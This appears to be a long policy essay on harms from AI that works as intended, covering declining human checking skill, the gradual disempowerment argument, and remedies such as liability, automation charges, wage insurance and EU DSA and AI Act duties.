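Skill in checking is harder to do without. If a share *e* of an AI's outputs is wrong and a person catches a share *c* of the errors, then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of the outputs is wrong and goes uncaught. With 1 percent of outputs wrong and a checker who catches 80 percent of them, two errors remain in every 1,000 outputs. If the checker's skill declines and the catch rate drops to 40 percent, six remain. To compensate, the AI would have to cut its errors to a third. It may well improve that much, or an automatic test may catch the errors instead. But where neither happens, human checking becomes a weaker safeguard as skill declines, even if the rules still require a person to check everything.

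A hospital that lets skills decline can still hire a doctor who trained elsewhere, but not if skills decline at every hospital. If employers also hire fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest, fewer people start to learn at all.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People whose work others need also have some power over them. An employer has a reason to treat a skilled worker well, and a government has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of humanity's influence depends on this, and that AI could remove it. In outline, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

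1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI will be able to replace people in most of these roles, which weakens both kinds of influence.
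4. Competition rewards firms and states that rely on people less, so those that hold back lose ground.
5. When people lose influence in one area, they become less able to protect themselves in the others.
6. People could therefore lose, gradually and permanently, the power to command resources or affect what happens to them.

People could lose their influence even if every AI does what it is told. Kulveit and colleagues still consider the end point of this loss an existential catastrophe, because people without resources or influence might not be able to secure even food and shelter.

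In the economy, people are both workers and customers. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Suppose output grows from 100 to 2,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 5 percent. Wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers are richer, but firms have less reason to cater to them because wages are a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that necessities become unaffordable. In a model they present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. If that is right, healthy wages today are little evidence that wages will stay healthy. The forecast is also hard to test, because both rising and falling wages would be consistent with it.

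States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and troops. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what the law means and how to write it.

According to the cultural part of the argument, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material themselves, and they learn from what earlier systems produced. One example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that they could easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. The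 harm was small, and this is weak evidence for a claim about whole cultures.

Premise 5 is the most original part of the argument. If the state makes up for lost wages in the obvious way, by redistributing AI profits, it gains power over the people who live on those payments, and they have less influence over it because they pay little tax and depend on its money. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains power over what they see. Companies can also use their wealth to weaken the rules that restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

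The steps have very different support:

| Step | Evidence today | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | The history of taxation and political rights | Laws and elections would not be enough without this need |
| AI replaces people | Less hiring of young people in exposed occupations; rapid gains on tests of real projects | AI takes over nearly all roles, although total US employment has kept growing |
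| Competition rewards those who rely on people less | Firms' clear incentive to cut costs | No law or agreement restrains this for long |
| Losses spread from one area to another | Past industries that turned wealth into political influence | Losses spread faster than people correct them |
| People permanently lose influence | None | The whole step |

A short-lived drop in scores on fractions is weak evidence about whether citizens will control their governments, so Liu and colleagues overreach when they present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Published probabilities also add little. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but this is one person's judgement.

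### Can people keep power without their work?

Some people already have influence without working. Politicians in many democracies, for example, take great care not to offend pensioners. Courts also protect children and people with severe disabilities, whatever they contribute to the economy. This is good evidence that votes and rights can matter on their own.

But these groups live in states that still depend on most of their citizens, and their rights depend on people who carry out the rules. A president who loses an election usually leaves, partly because soldiers and officials would refuse orders to keep the loser in power. Courts also rely on others to enforce their judgments. If this need for cooperation is what protects voters, automating the army, the police and the civil service is much more dangerous than automating company offices. That would be a narrower problem than the one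 Kulveit and colleagues describe, and legislatures could address it without stopping firms from using AI, for example by requiring human officers to approve any use of force. Rivalry between states would give governments a reason to weaken such a rule.

Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people, since they would receive income without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of their families stayed rich for generations, so ownership may protect living standards better than influence. People who own nothing would not be protected unless governments first gave them a share.

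States that live on oil or other resource income are the closest real test. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research on these "rentier states", which describes how a government that needs little tax becomes more independent of its citizens. Citizens take less part in politics, and the government spends its income on keeping elites and the military loyal. This only partly supports the second premise. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, so they cannot show what a state would do if it needed almost nobody. Several Gulf monarchies also give their citizens generous services but little political say, which looks more like relative disempowerment than destitution.

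Whether democracy came before the resource wealth also seems to matter. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Many countries that expect large AI profits also have working courts and parliaments, so Norway may be a better guide for them than a monarchy that built its institutions on oil money. But Norway also continued to tax its citizens and rely on their work, so its experience does not settle what would happen if a state no longer needed either. Kulveit and colleagues use resource states only as an illustration.

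### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, but hardly any that slows it down. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. AI will also spread unevenly. The European Union has stronger job protection and stricter rules than the United States, and China's government controls deployment more tightly, so a single global outcome seems unlikely.

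Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Fear of advanced AI could change politics before the technology arrives, an upheaval Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction might keep it from coming true.

This objection is strong against the idea that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but weaker against the idea that it would happen at all. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can entrench those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues consider regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps because countries that restrain AI may fall behind those that do not. Their argument also contains a partial answer to the historical examples.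 Screenwriters could win concessions because studios needed their scripts, but a strike by workers an employer no longer needs costs it nothing, so resistance is more likely to succeed early, while workers are still needed.

### Would loyal AI prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if everyone had an AI that loyally served their interests, because institutions can drift away from people's interests while each system does what its user wants. In the earlier example of a thousand firms that share the cost of adoption, a perfectly loyal adviser would have told each firm to adopt, although all of them ended up worse off.

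But a very capable adviser could do more than recommend the best individual choice. It could warn its client that everyone is heading for a bad result, find millions of others in the same position, and negotiate an agreement that none of them could have arranged alone. It could also read every bill and company report, which few citizens have time to do. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose "AI delegates" of this kind. Someone would still have to enforce the agreement, as with a promise among competing firms to automate less.

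AI delegates would also depend on their clients' bargaining power. A union's negotiator can win higher pay because the members can stop work, and a more skilled negotiator could not replace that threat. AI that serves people well would therefore help them most while they still have work and votes to bargain with. They could use that leverage to secure something that lasts longer, such as a legal right to a share of AI profits.

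## How these harms could be detected and reduced

People have to notice a harm and estimate its size before they can tax it, insure against it or forbid it. When AI works as intended, there may be no crash or complaint to draw attention to the harm, so someone has to look for it.

### Forecasts, comparisons and indicators

In an impact assessment, a deployer or regulator forecasts a system's effects before it goes into use. This is the only method that can prevent the first harm. In Chicago, an assessor could have foreseen that officers answering gunshot alerts would have less time for other callers. But estimating how much less would have required a small trial, and even a trial would probably not have shown that officers would reach urgent callers two minutes later. Forecasts are even less reliable when the harm depends on other organisations, because no company knows how many others will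 automate their accounts.

A staged introduction gives a measurement instead. The system starts in some places before others, and researchers calculate

effect = change where the system runs − change where it does not yet run

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. Topper and Ferrazares could measure Chicago's delays because the city had installed its sensors district by district.

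The method underestimates a harm that spreads to the comparison group. Suppose firms in one town adopt invoice software and clerks' employment there falls by 6 percent. Some of the dismissed clerks take jobs in the next town, which is the comparison group, and employment among local clerks there falls by 2 percent. The method then gives an effect of 4 percent instead of 6 and omits the loss in the second town.

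Researchers can detect such spillovers by varying how many people or firms take part in each place. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They varied the share of eligible young job seekers offered a job-placement service across 235 French areas, from none to all. Those who got help found work sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not. In the earlier model of a thousand firms, three regions with 100, 400 and 700 adopters would have outside costs of 1.5, 6 and 10.5 per adopter. If total harm were proportional to the number of adopters, the cost per adopter would be the same in all three.

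Public indicators cover the whole country and include effects that spread. Examples are the share of young entrants who find work in occupations exposed to AI, the time a journal takes to reach a decision, and profit margins at petrol stations. But these indicators reveal harm late and cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. Economists have more than three years of payroll data and still disagree about how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI.

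Better records of AI adoption would help more than further indicators. Researchers have often had to infer adoption from price movements or job advertisements. If large employers had to report when they introduced an AI system and for what task, researchers could link these dates to payroll and price data.

Even a perfect estimate of the total harm would not show how much any one firm had caused. When all thousand firms in the model have adopted, removing any one of them would reduce the outside cost by about 30. Adding up these reductions for all the firms gives about 30,000, twice the actual harm, because it counts each pair of adopters twice. Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers is no easier, because the developer made the software available to everyone but each employer decided whether to dismiss its clerks.

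An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that harms arise from interactions between technology and its social setting, so making each component safer may not reduce them. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system even though neglected public services had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that deployers assess their own uses of AI rather than systemic risks. That is sensible for a small firm, but someone who can see all the adopters, such as a regulator or a very large supplier, then has to assess the systemic risks.

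### What experts expect and whom they hold responsible

Where measurements are missing, expert surveys at least show which harms specialists would look for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

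The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments take no further measures. With "pragmatic" measures, five remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralization (11 percent). The last three can arise without a malfunction or a malicious user.

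These probabilities are easy to misread because "catastrophe" covered harms of very different severity. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Two million people who each lost a year of work worth $50,000 would reach the financial threshold, so an 11 percent chance of catastrophe from unemployment is far less serious than an 11 percent chance of a million deaths. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for power centralization without further measures ran from 12 to 25 percent.

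The experts agreed more about who is responsible. For nearly every risk, they rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues add that model-level safeguards cannot resolve risks that come from market structure, and they assign those risks to competition policy and labour protection. They did not ask the experts which measures would work.

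### Liability usually needs a defect or a breach

A person harmed by a single deployment might sue. A new EU directive, which member states must apply by December 9, 2026, makes this easier. Under it, manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to Covington (2025), it covers AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) calls it the main route to compensation for consumers harmed by AI, now that the European Commission has shelved a separate directive on AI liability.

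But the product must still be defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Invoice software that approves the right invoices is not defective, and the directive does not compensate a clerk for lost wages alone. Even the time limit for claims depends on a defect. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that an injured person has three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

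Negligence does not require a defective product, but it does require a breach of a duty to take care. Under a well-known American test, a defendant was careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution and *P* × *L* is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the model, not adopting costs a firm 10. The first adopter adds 0.015 to the harm and passes the test easily, while the thousandth adds 30 and fails it, although both behaved identically and neither knew how many others would adopt. In practice a clerk's claim would probably fail earlier, because courts seldom recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

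Strict liability would make deployers pay for harm however careful they had been and however well the system worked. Its effect depends on how courts divide the damages. If each firm in the model pays for the harm that its own adoption adds, adoption stops at the best level, about 333 firms. If the firms share the total equally, each of *n* adopters pays 0.015*n*, and adoption continues until that reaches 10, at about 667 firms, where the net benefit to society is zero. Equal sharing is the more natural rule for a court. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court divided liability among makers of a harmful drug by market share because the victims could not tell whose product had injured them.

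Strict liability also depends on someone suing, but few callers would go to court over a two-minute delay, and none could prove that the sensors had caused theirs. It doesn't reward benefits to other people either, so Chicago would have paid for the delays but received nothing for gunshot victims whom ambulances reached sooner. Strict liability therefore suits concentrated harms with identifiable victims much better than small losses spread over a city.

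### Charges and caps on total volume

A charge per adoption does not require anyone to sue, but a flat charge works badly in the simple model. All thousand firms gain exactly 10, so a charge of 9 deters none of them and a charge of 11 deters them all. Real firms gain different amounts. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20, so the average is still 10, and the outside cost is unchanged, the best outcome is 400 adopters, because the 400th firm gains 12 and adds 0.03 × 400 = 12 to the outside cost.

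| Policy | Adopters | Total gain | Outside cost | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | −5,000 |
| Charge of 12 | 400 | 6,400 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Cap of 400, permits auctioned | 400 | 6,400 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Cap of 400, permits drawn by lot | 400 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The charge and the auction select the firms that gain most, while the lottery selects firms regardless of how much they gain. The charge also raises 4,800, which is enough to compensate everyone who lost, with half left over. The table does not include this money as a cost because it is only a transfer.

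A government that misjudges firms' gains will set the wrong charge or the wrong cap. If every firm gained 3 more than officials believed, the ideal number of adopters would be 460. A charge of 12 would admit 550 and produce total welfare of about 5,090, while a cap of 400 would produce 5,200. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a cap tends to do better when harm rises steeply with volume, as it does here, and a charge when it does not. A larger problem in practice is that nobody knows how much harm one more automated office does to others, so any charge would begin as a rough guess.

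Institutions that receive too many submissions are in a better position because they can count them. For the scientist who values acceptance at 100 hours of free time, a fee worth 19 hours would offset the work that agents save, so submitting with less than a 20 percent chance of acceptance would again be pointless. If the conference refunds the fee on acceptance, the fee must be worth about 24 hours to keep the same threshold, but an author with a 60 percent chance would pay the equivalent of less than 10 hours on average. Fees exclude people who can't afford them unless the institution grants exemptions. A cap on submissions per author avoids that problem but doesn't limit the number of authors, which may be why STOC's submissions doubled despite its cap.

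Charging people to report security flaws would be a mistake, because accurate reports are valuable, so adding capacity is a better option. In the earlier example of a queue with 99 arrivals a week, raising weekly capacity from 100 items to 105 cuts the average wait from five working days to less than one. Paying for a few more maintainers could therefore shorten waits considerably, although the benefit disappears if arrivals keep growing.

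### Help for people who have already lost work

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone's new job pays less than their old one. A US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme roughly paid for itself. Younger workers might respond differently.

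The results of retraining vary widely. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers in a trade programme that mainly offered retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers outside it, though they were no longer earning more per year by the end. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), a randomised evaluation of general federal training funds, found little sign of higher earnings after 30 months. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports better trial results for programmes that select their applicants and train them for particular local employers. But these programmes trained people for work that employers wanted done, and AI makes it harder to know what work employers will want done in five years.

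The harm that shows most clearly in the payroll data is that some graduates are never hired. Wage insurance and retraining for displaced workers don't fit this harm because they are designed for people who have lost a job. Making young workers cheaper to hire might help. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) reports that when Sweden roughly halved payroll tax for young workers, their employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. A tax on layoffs could reduce hiring further, because employers would expect to pay if they later dismissed the people they hired.

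Taxes on automation would affect the employer's choice between people and machines. In the earlier model of seven competing firms, each task a firm automates reduces its rivals' sales by 0.30. A tax of that amount per automated task would reduce the automated share from 65 percent to 35 percent, the level that is best for the firms jointly. A tax on profits would not reduce it, because the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax.

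The evidence on taxing automation comes almost entirely from models. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent, and that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate that the ideal tax on industrial robots is only 1 to 3.7 percent of their value. Software is harder to tax than robots because the same accounting package may replace a clerk in one office and help one in another. Removing the tax advantage of machines doesn't require telling these uses apart, so it seems a better first step than a special tax on AI.

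### Keeping decisions and prices independent

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to fix prices. If two sellers' agents independently learn to avoid price wars, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Since 2023, however, German law has allowed the competition authority to order remedies even if no firm has broken a rule, once an inquiry has found that competition in a market is seriously and persistently disturbed. British market investigations work in a similar way. An authority could use such powers to limit how often petrol stations change their prices. The risk is that it acts against high prices that have an innocent explanation, such as rising costs.

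When employers share a hiring model, even a few independent decisions can make it much less likely that all of them reject the same qualified applicant. Suppose again that ten employers share a model that wrongly rejects a fifth of qualified applicants. If two switch to independent evaluators who are just as error-prone, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 125. If all ten keep the model but each interviews a random tenth of the people it rejects, a qualified applicant's chance of getting no interview falls to about 1 in 14. These interviews take time, but they also show the employer how often the model is wrong.

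Requiring employers to buy from different suppliers would achieve less, since the suppliers' models make many of the same mistakes. The case for any of these measures is stronger for bank accounts or insurance than for scarce jobs, where the measures mostly change who is left out.

### Labels on synthetic media

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's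 *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

The labelling duties apply even without deception or a fault in the system, so they cover comedians as well as forgers. They are therefore among the few binding rules aimed directly at harm from AI that works as intended. They came into force too recently for anyone to know how widely people comply, and an unlabelled clip may still be AI-generated.

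### A legal duty to look for systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for harm themselves, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to elections, media pluralism, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A service can breach these duties even if its software works as intended and nobody abuses it.

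TikTok designed its feed to recommend more of whatever a user watches. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how this can lead to endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image and damage viewers' mental health. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough about it, as Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The case goes somewhat beyond harm from intended operation, because the viewers chose to open the app.

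The finding is preliminary. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok rejected an earlier finding, about infinite scroll and other addictive features, as "categorically false". Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which could be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, met its reported 2025 sales target.

The first assessments achieved much less than the text of the law might suggest. Nineteen services published assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls their publication a welcome step towards transparency, but finds that the companies largely neglected the role of design and gave too little detail on their data and methods for outsiders to check the results.

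A second set followed in November 2025. Two civil society organisations, Liberties and EPD, reviewed its coverage of elections and public debate in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). The law also covers harms that involve no misuse, but the review concludes that the platforms still mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that others might abuse. The platforms listed many countermeasures but published no baseline figures, so outsiders could not tell whether any had worked.

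They have a reason to do so, because a company that describes its own design as harmful gives regulators evidence against itself. But the Commission has begun to penalize companies that leave such harms out of their risk assessments. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults: Temu had relied on general information about its industry, seriously underestimated how often customers meet illegal products, and failed to examine how its own recommendations might spread them. Temu disagreed with the decision. By October it had an approved plan that included "reliable metrics" and a review of its recommender systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

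The Temu case and the European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta on December 3 both involve people breaking the rules, by selling illegal goods in the first and running scam advertisements in the second. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, so recording it each year did not reduce it. The TikTok case will be a better test of whether the law can change a design that harms people without anyone breaking the rules.

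On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, with duties that begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and that it is not settled whether OpenAI must also assess ordinary chat as a "related system". They expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, a harm similar to the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and might use it to study whether millions of people receive similar answers to political questions.

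The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not list lost work among its risks, and a supplier of invoice software is not a platform. Extending the DSA's approach to such suppliers would require a new law. Such a law would make most sense for companies with very many customers, since only they can see a system's combined effect across all their customers.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of early action can argue that much of the harm is uncertain because the studies of jobs and writing conflict. Limits also do harm that nobody sees, because they prevent software from finding cancers and making services cheaper.

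The strength of this argument depends largely on whether people can undo the harm later. Suppose a government does not know whether the outside cost of adoption by the thousand identical firms is as large as in the model or zero. It can let all the firms adopt at once, or it can limit adoption to 333 firms for one year, by the end of which it will know the outside cost. The table gives total welfare over ten years.

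| | Outside cost is large | Outside cost is zero |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and adoption is permanent | −50,000 | 100,000 |
| No limit, but the government can reduce adoption after a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Limit for one year, then the best policy | 16,667 | 93,330 |

If adoption is permanent, the limit is worthwhile when the chance of a large harm exceeds 9 percent, but if the government can reverse adoption after a year, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. A hiring model or a pricing prompt is easy to replace, so there is a good case for observing its effects before limiting it. The damage is much harder to repair when a generation of graduates never gets a first job or a profession stops training beginners. The example assumes that a year is long enough to learn whether the harm is large, which may be optimistic, and temporary limits tend to become permanent.

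Firms may also move, or never start. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimates that the EU's privacy law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worth little, but nobody can assess the ones that never appeared. Governments can reduce the incentive to move by regulating where people use a system rather than where a company builds it, as the DSA does. A charge on automated accounts in France would then apply equally to French and American software. It would still disadvantage French exporters against foreign rivals that automate without paying, so charges on traded industries work best when several countries adopt them together.

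### What developers can do and what needs a government

Developers are well placed to detect harm because they can see how thousands of customers use their models. They could publish anonymised data on which occupations' tasks customers automate and how fast this changes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of its code of practice that analysing usage can be part of monitoring a model after release. But a developer that can see its model processing a customer's invoices can't see whether the customer has stopped hiring clerks. Only a government can require employers to report such changes and can link their reports to tax records.

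Developers can also make inexpensive changes to their products. They can mark what their models generate, as Anthropic has set out to do with Claude's text, give more varied suggestions to people who ask for ideas, and set tutoring products to give hints before answers. They can also agree on a manageable pace for security reports with the maintainers who receive them. These steps are most realistic where developers would lose few customers by taking them.

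If only one developer limits sales of a useful product, customers will mostly go to its rivals. An agreement among competitors to limit supply could break competition law, even if its purpose is good. A legislature can authorise such an agreement or impose the same limit on every developer. It can also tax the firms that gain and compensate the people who lose, even if neither group buys from a developer.
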